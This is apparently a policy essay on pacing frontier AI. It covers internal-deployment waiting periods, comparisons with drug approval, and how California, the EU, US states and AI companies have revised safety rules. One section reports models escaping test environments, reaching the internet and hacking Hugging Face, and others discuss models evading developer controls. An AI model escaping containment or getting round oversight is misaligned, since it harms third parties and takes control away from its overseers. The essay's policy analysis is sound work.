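A decision not to release a model protects customers, but the developer's staff use each model before any customer does, and may spend weeks or months writing code and doing research with it. This is a large gap in any system of release stages. A drug company can't use an unapproved drug to discover the next one, but an AI company can do roughly that with an unreleased model. Someone could also steal an unreleased model, or its developer could lose control of it.

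In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block either step if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build later ones would also apply to internal use, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.

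Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors. The company has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and delayed full internal use of another model.

The training delay probably does little to slow AI down. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model he used slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress. A 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it for every new model. Lifland expects that this would delay the full automation of AI research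 by about two weeks.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because research continues with the best model that has already finished its wait, which is only slightly less capable than the newest one. Amodei had earlier written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. To gain even one year, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit research on AI capabilities to 15 percent of a company's computing power. All of these estimates come from one group or its model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

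Lost time is also a poor measure of a stage meant to produce evidence, just as it would be for a phase 2 drug trial. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring during its delay, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but fixing even one serious flaw could matter more than three lost days.

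A waiting period produces evidence only if somebody has to test the model during it. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a rule that makes this connection:

1. The developer saves a version of the model during training and sends an outside auditor its hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights.
2. For a fixed number of days, perhaps ten at first and up to 90 later, staff may use that version only for safety tests.
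3. When the period ends, they may use it for other work, and the auditor can check from the hash that it is the version they tested.

Training can continue throughout, because stopping it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage. The period may need to grow as models become more capable, because some of their problems, such as those involving long tasks or many AI agents working together, take longer to appear.

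### How far the comparison with medicines holds

| | New medicines | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Does a stage limit exposure? | Yes, mostly to patients in the trial | Only partly, since one user can harm many other people |
| Does harm show within the stage? | Common harms usually do, but rare or slow ones may not | Hacking ability can, but misuse and social effects mostly don't |
| Can a regulator withdraw approval? | Yes, though it has often taken years | Quickly if the developer runs the model, but not if its weights are public |
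| Do rivals keep moving? | Yes, but they need the same regulator's approval to sell in the same market | Yes, and foreign rivals may face no stages at all |

Patients who join a drug trial accept a risk to themselves, whereas a single attacker using an AI model can harm thousands of people who never agreed to any risk. An AI regulator therefore has to care more about who gets early access than about how many people do. Banks and power companies are sensible choices because they are unlikely to attack anyone, but for the same reason, their use of the model will reveal little about what criminals would do with it. Drug trials have a milder form of this problem when they leave out frail patients who will later take the drug.

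A staged release can reveal only the harms that occur during the stage. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million. A preview with 10,000 conversations has about a 1 percent chance of including one of these, while 100 million conversations after release would include about a hundred. Testers can improve the odds by deliberately trying to provoke dangerous behavior, which doctors can't do with patients, but they have to guess where to look. A thirty-day preview is also far too short to show whether a model makes junior lawyers unemployable.

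A longer stage wouldn't necessarily help, because evidence about AI goes out of date. A drug approved in 2015 is the same chemical today, so a late trial is still useful. In the 3.1 years that a cancer drug typically needs for confirmation, AI time horizons would double about ten times at the rate METR estimated in November. By the end of such a study, few people would still be using the model. Regulators would need to get most of their evidence before release, or work out how much evidence from one model applies to the next.

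AI models can be withdrawn faster than medicines. Anthropic's models ran on computers that the company controlled or could cut off, so it could stop access almost at once and restore it when the filter was ready. That speed depends on the developer keeping the weights private. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

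Fable 5 was also new in June, so few customers can have depended on it. A government that tried to suspend a model after hospitals had used it for two years might face something like the Avastin hearing. The government would also need clearer legal authority. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure and court review. Court review would let companies appeal, as drug companies can, while the model stayed out of use.

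A drug company that has to wait for a trial loses sales, but its competitors can't sell to the same patients without approval of their own. AI developers have no assurance that their competitors will be held back in the same way. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by AI company employees, describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei puts their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months.

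A law that applied to every American developer would remove much of the competitive pressure between them, but it wouldn't bind Chinese companies. If Gould and Bostock are right that a 60-day wait sets a developer back 126 days, the wait would use up between a third and two thirds of a six-to-12-month lead over China, unless China slowed down as well. A 30-day review before release uses up much less of the lead, mainly because the developer can keep using the model to build the next one during the government's tests.

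## How AI rules have been revised so far

Most AI laws are less than three years old, but legislators, regulators and companies have already changed, or proposed changing, several of their own rules. These cases are the most direct test so far of whether people revise AI rules when new evidence appears, how long revisions take, and whether they make the rules stricter or weaker.

### The hack that California's law missed

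In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, undergo yearly outside audits and keep the ability to shut them down promptly (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). On September 29, 2025, he signed SB 53, a milder law that relies on disclosure. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes disclosure as a way to build the evidence base for future regulation.

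California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer of such models with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it at least once a year. Developers must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.

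To help the state learn from the law, legislators also required the Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, starting January 1, 2027. By the same date, and every year afterwards, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department can't change them itself, so any update needs a new law.

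The first serious test came before either report was due. In late July 2026, two models escaped OpenAI's internal test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that none of these incidents triggered SB 53, and the public learned of the Hugging Face hack because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

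The gap is in the definition of a critical safety incident. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A cyberattack by a model counts only if it does catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls can count without hurting anyone, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state said the Hugging Face hack didn't reach the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

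The yearly review might well have missed this gap too. The Department of Technology must review the three definitions that determine which companies and models the law covers, and OpenAI is plainly covered. Nobody has to review the definition of an incident. The yearly summary wouldn't have helped either, because the office can only summarise incidents that somebody reports.

SB 53's drafters did not want to base regulation on predictions, but they still had to predict what kind of evidence would matter. They assumed that the first incident the state needed to hear about would injure someone or nearly cause a catastrophe.

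Officials may have had some warning from another source. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't tell whether any mentioned models escaping from tests.

### From the hack to a new law

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on August 21 it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, as well as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose the third party's confidential information. That wording fits the Hugging Face hack but would apparently leave out a model that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring without touching anyone else's systems. However, OpenAI also asked for stronger safeguards against models that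 get around internal controls.

In September Newsom signed two laws on auditing. SB 813 creates a way for the state to approve organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. Moses points out that neither law requires developers to be audited.

Newsom then sought stronger measures, signing the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on September 18. The order cites AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons. It gave a state agency until November 16 to advise on outside auditors inside AI companies, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a definition of critical safety incidents that includes loss of control. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) notes that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years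 earlier.

The Governor of California published the recommendations on November 18 in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under them, the state would set minimum safety standards, and independent organisations would test models during training, development and deployment. Officials could order an emergency shutdown and cap "recursive self-improvement", in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

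The state moved quickly, producing these recommendations less than four months after the hack. But they aren't law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January. California bills usually take effect in the January after they pass. Legislators can make a bill apply sooner with a two-thirds vote, and in some cases the state can also act sooner through the budget or emergency powers. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would apply from January 2028, 17 months after the hack. At METR's estimated rate, AI time horizons would grow about 26-fold in that time.

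*Trust but Verify*, written by researchers at GovAI and elsewhere for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reviews California's SB 53 a year after it passed. It finds that risks that were hypothetical in 2025 have become documented concerns, including models exploiting unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases. It still calls the law a critical first step, but says California also needs a stronger system for evaluating models and a response to possible recursive self-improvement.

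The Carnegie report also predicts that California's early choices, such as which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks must be, will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. Even a law designed to help legislators learn can therefore lock in some of its first assumptions. Several contributors to the report have since moved to OpenAI, Anthropic or the Office of Emergency Services, so some of them now have a stake in how the state applies the law.

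Lobbying helped make SB 53 narrow. Technology companies lobbied to weaken the bill before it passed, according to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025). Late amendments reduced the number of employees it protects as whistleblowers, Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, told Pho that the governor should have gone with the original.

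The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, by contrast, praises SB 53 for building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. In 2025, that principle reasonably supported a narrow definition. Since July, though, models have demonstrated that they can break into other companies' systems, so the same principle now supports a wider one.

### Other states copy, add and retreat

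New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. All three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws and argues that mandatory transparency is the right way to start regulating a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

According to Fortune (2026), an Illinois bill borrows from the other two states and would also require an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own safety policies. The bill was on the governor's desk by mid-June, less than nine months after Newsom signed California's SB 53 and before California had tightened its own law. But the auditor would check only whether a company follows its policy, so a company with a weak policy could pass.

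Other states have rolled back or narrowed their AI legislation. President Trump's order of December 11, 2025 pressured states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy, partly by threatening to withhold federal money. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* attributes the changes in several states, including Colorado, Utah and Texas, to the order. The order didn't stop the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Illinois considered its bill under this pressure, and Fortune reported that the bill's sponsor dismissed Trump's threat.

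OpenAI has proposed writing the three state laws into federal law and then preventing states from making their own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this "reverse federalism". A single national law would spare companies from following many different ones, but it would also take away states' power to fix a mistake. If, in June, Congress had adopted California's definition of an incident and barred states from changing it, the July hack would have fallen outside the law nationwide, and California could only have asked Congress to act.

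### Europe's computing threshold

The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, gives an agency more power to update a rule than SB 53 does. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer then has extra duties. The European Commission can change this threshold itself, through a delegated act, when necessary to reflect technical developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

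Updating the number should therefore be easy, but the Commission hadn't done it by spring 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission's internal plans in February prioritized reviewing the threshold that year and ranked codes of practice and the wider criteria for systemic risk lower. In April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the number reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months.

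Part of the difficulty may be that the threshold could need to move in either direction. The Commission would have to raise it to keep covering only the most advanced models, but lower it to keep covering every model above a fixed level of danger. Scher and Thiergart use a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take only about 4 × 10²³ in 2026.

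Californian legislators decided in advance that SB 53 should stay focused on the frontier. The Department of Technology must recommend definitions that maintain this focus, so it will usually advise raising the threshold. The legislature also wrote into the law that models behind the frontier may become dangerous later, and that it may then need to pass more legislation. An agency that knows what a threshold is for can update it without debating its purpose each time.

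The EU also has a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the Act. In principle, officials can update a code faster than legislators can amend a law. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter whose signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to check those claims, including how much computing power a developer has used. A more accurate threshold would do little if nobody could verify which models exceed it.

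### The 2026 delay in Europe

The EU has made one large revision to its AI Act, and it mostly postponed rules. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on November 19, 2025, and it entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that helps decide whom to hire, were due to begin six days later. These were the first formal amendments to the Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

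| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into products such as toys and lifts | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | New | December 2, 2026 |

The Omnibus also simplified some paperwork, but not all of the package was deregulatory. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office.

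The Commission first proposed that high-risk duties would start only after it confirmed that companies had the technical standards or guidelines they needed to comply. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that companies would then have had six months to comply for stand-alone systems and twelve months for systems built into products. If the standards never came, the duties would still have begun on the dates in the table. The European Parliament and the member states dropped the condition and kept only those final dates, which Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, describes as "new fixed dates".

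With the trigger, the duties could have started earlier. If the Commission had confirmed the standards in January 2027, for example, companies that sell hiring software would have had to comply in July instead of December. Fixed dates rule out an earlier start but provide certainty. They also remove the Commission's discretion over when to declare the standards ready, so companies have one less reason to lobby.

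The delay can be read as a sensible adjustment. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* describes the extra time as a chance for developers, manufacturers and regulators to prepare. A company that has to comply before the standards exist must guess what regulators will accept, and may pay for the wrong changes. Regulators who aren't ready can't enforce the duties consistently.

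The other reading is that the EU merely bought time. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that legislators postponed those demands instead of fixing them. People who want stronger protection can also object, because someone unfairly rejected by hiring software in early 2027 won't have the safeguards the original Act promised.

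The best way to judge between these readings is by what officials do with the extra 16 months. The Commission has shown some sign of preparation. It has drafted a template for assessing how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, invited the organisations that will use the template to test it, and is taking comments until January 15, 2027. If the standards and guidance are ready by the end of 2027, the delay will look like a reasonable correction to an over-optimistic timetable. Another postponement would make Raposo's reading much more convincing.

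In summer 2026, the EU postponed duties concerning uses such as hiring, while incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models gave it reason to use other rules more actively. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were, whether they affected the EU, and how the companies changed their safety practices afterwards. The open letter calls on the Commission to go further if necessary, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

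### Company frameworks

A company can revise its safety framework faster than a government can revise a law. Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

Leading AI companies have both loosened and tightened their safety frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its framework. It also said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers its framework covers. The two companies made nearly opposite decisions about much the same risk within five months, so it is unlikely that both were simply following the evidence.

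OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules again within about a month of the July hack, much faster than any legislature has acted. But a company can only respond to problems it has noticed, and according to Constantin, a breakout had gone on for months before the hack.

SB 53 makes these revisions more important, because a large developer now has a legal duty to follow its own framework. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also can't make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework. A developer can still drop a promise if it does so publicly. The law doesn't require the justification to be good or an official to approve it.

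California's November recommendations would address this by letting the state set a minimum standard. Developers could then improve their frameworks as quickly as they liked but couldn't go below that minimum. There may be enough agreement to write such a standard, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks despite federal opposition to state laws. But companies agree much more readily on publishing a framework than on what it must contain.

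### What prompted each change

| Rule | Who can revise it | What prompted change | Time taken | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | The legislature, with yearly advice on three definitions | Models that escaped from tests | Under four months to recommendations, but no amendment yet | Stricter, if legislators agree |
| EU duties for high-risk uses (2024) | The Parliament and member states | Unfinished preparations and complaints about burden | Eight months from proposal to law | Later start |
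| EU computing threshold (2024) | The Commission | More models passing it | No commitment by April 2026 | Undecided |
| AI legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas | Each state's legislature | Federal pressure | Under a year | Weaker or narrower |
| OpenAI's framework (2023) | OpenAI | The July hack, in the latest case | Rewriting began within about a month | Not yet clear |

New evidence about risk prompted the proposals in California, but it came from a public incident that the company disclosed, not from SB 53's own reporting system. McCray and colleagues found a similar pattern in older fields, where rules often change only after they have visibly failed. The proposals might not have been made if the incident had been less embarrassing or the developer had not disclosed it.

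The European delay happened because the deadline was approaching, preparations weren't finished, and European leaders wanted to reduce the burden on business. Nobody had found that hiring software was less risky than legislators thought in 2024. Federal pressure on the states was also political. Trump's order threatened their funding and didn't rest on any finding that their laws were unnecessary.

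In these cases, evidence led to stricter rules, while politics and missed deadlines mostly weakened or postponed them. The cases are too few to generalize from, and the motives are mixed. Newsom attacks President Trump by name in his announcement, so he had political reasons to act as well as evidence. The EU has also renewed its push for global AI rules since the American midterm elections, partly because its leaders hope a weakened Trump will make agreement easier.

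The delays and rollbacks have also advanced further than the most ambitious proposals to tighten the rules. The EU has postponed its high-risk duties, while California does not yet require outside audits. The clearest exception is the European ban on AI-made intimate images, which began to apply just over four months after the Omnibus entered into force. It may have moved quickly because few companies were willing to defend the practice in public.

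### Rules that are easy to weaken

Critics of adaptive policy can use this record to argue that a rule that is easy to revise is also easy to weaken. Companies lobby constantly, while the public pays attention mainly after an incident. If a regulator can change a rule at any time, companies can wait until public attention fades or a friendlier government takes office. To weaken a rigid rule, they would at least have to win a public vote.

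Legislators can write one-way clauses, which let officials make a rule stricter but not weaker. California's SB 53 has a similar clause. It allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the Californian one, but only if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. If the federal rule later falls below that standard, the office must withdraw permission.

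A one-way clause can also preserve a mistake. If the Commission could only lower its computing threshold, it would have to keep applying extra duties to models long after they had become ordinary. A one-way clause would also have prevented regulators from relaxing the outdated rule about metal castings.

An evidence-bound clause is more flexible. It lets officials relax a rule, but only after an independent body finds that a stated condition holds. A legislature could, for example, let an agency raise a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations if outside testers reported that models between the two couldn't carry out serious cyberattacks. The agency could still tighten the rule quickly on weaker evidence, because a temporary restriction is usually easier to reverse than a model's release. Companies would have good reason to pay for careful tests, but someone else would need to choose the testers.

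The Commission's power to change the threshold is already partly tied to evidence, since it depends on technical progress and not on what companies can afford. Changes to company frameworks could be tied to evidence too. A law could let a developer strengthen its framework at once but require an outside auditor to approve any change that removed a safeguard. Under such a law, OpenAI would have needed evidence that persuasion was less dangerous, or that another safeguard covered it, before it stopped tracking persuasion.

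These clauses restrain agencies and companies much better than they restrain legislatures. The EU's high-risk duties had fixed dates in a binding law, and the Parliament and member states changed them through the ordinary legislative procedure in eight months. No clause in the original Act could have prevented this. But the change required a public proposal, months of negotiation and recorded votes, and lawmakers added the ban on intimate images during that process. A company can rewrite its own framework without any of these steps, though a law such as SB 53 can at least require it to explain the change.
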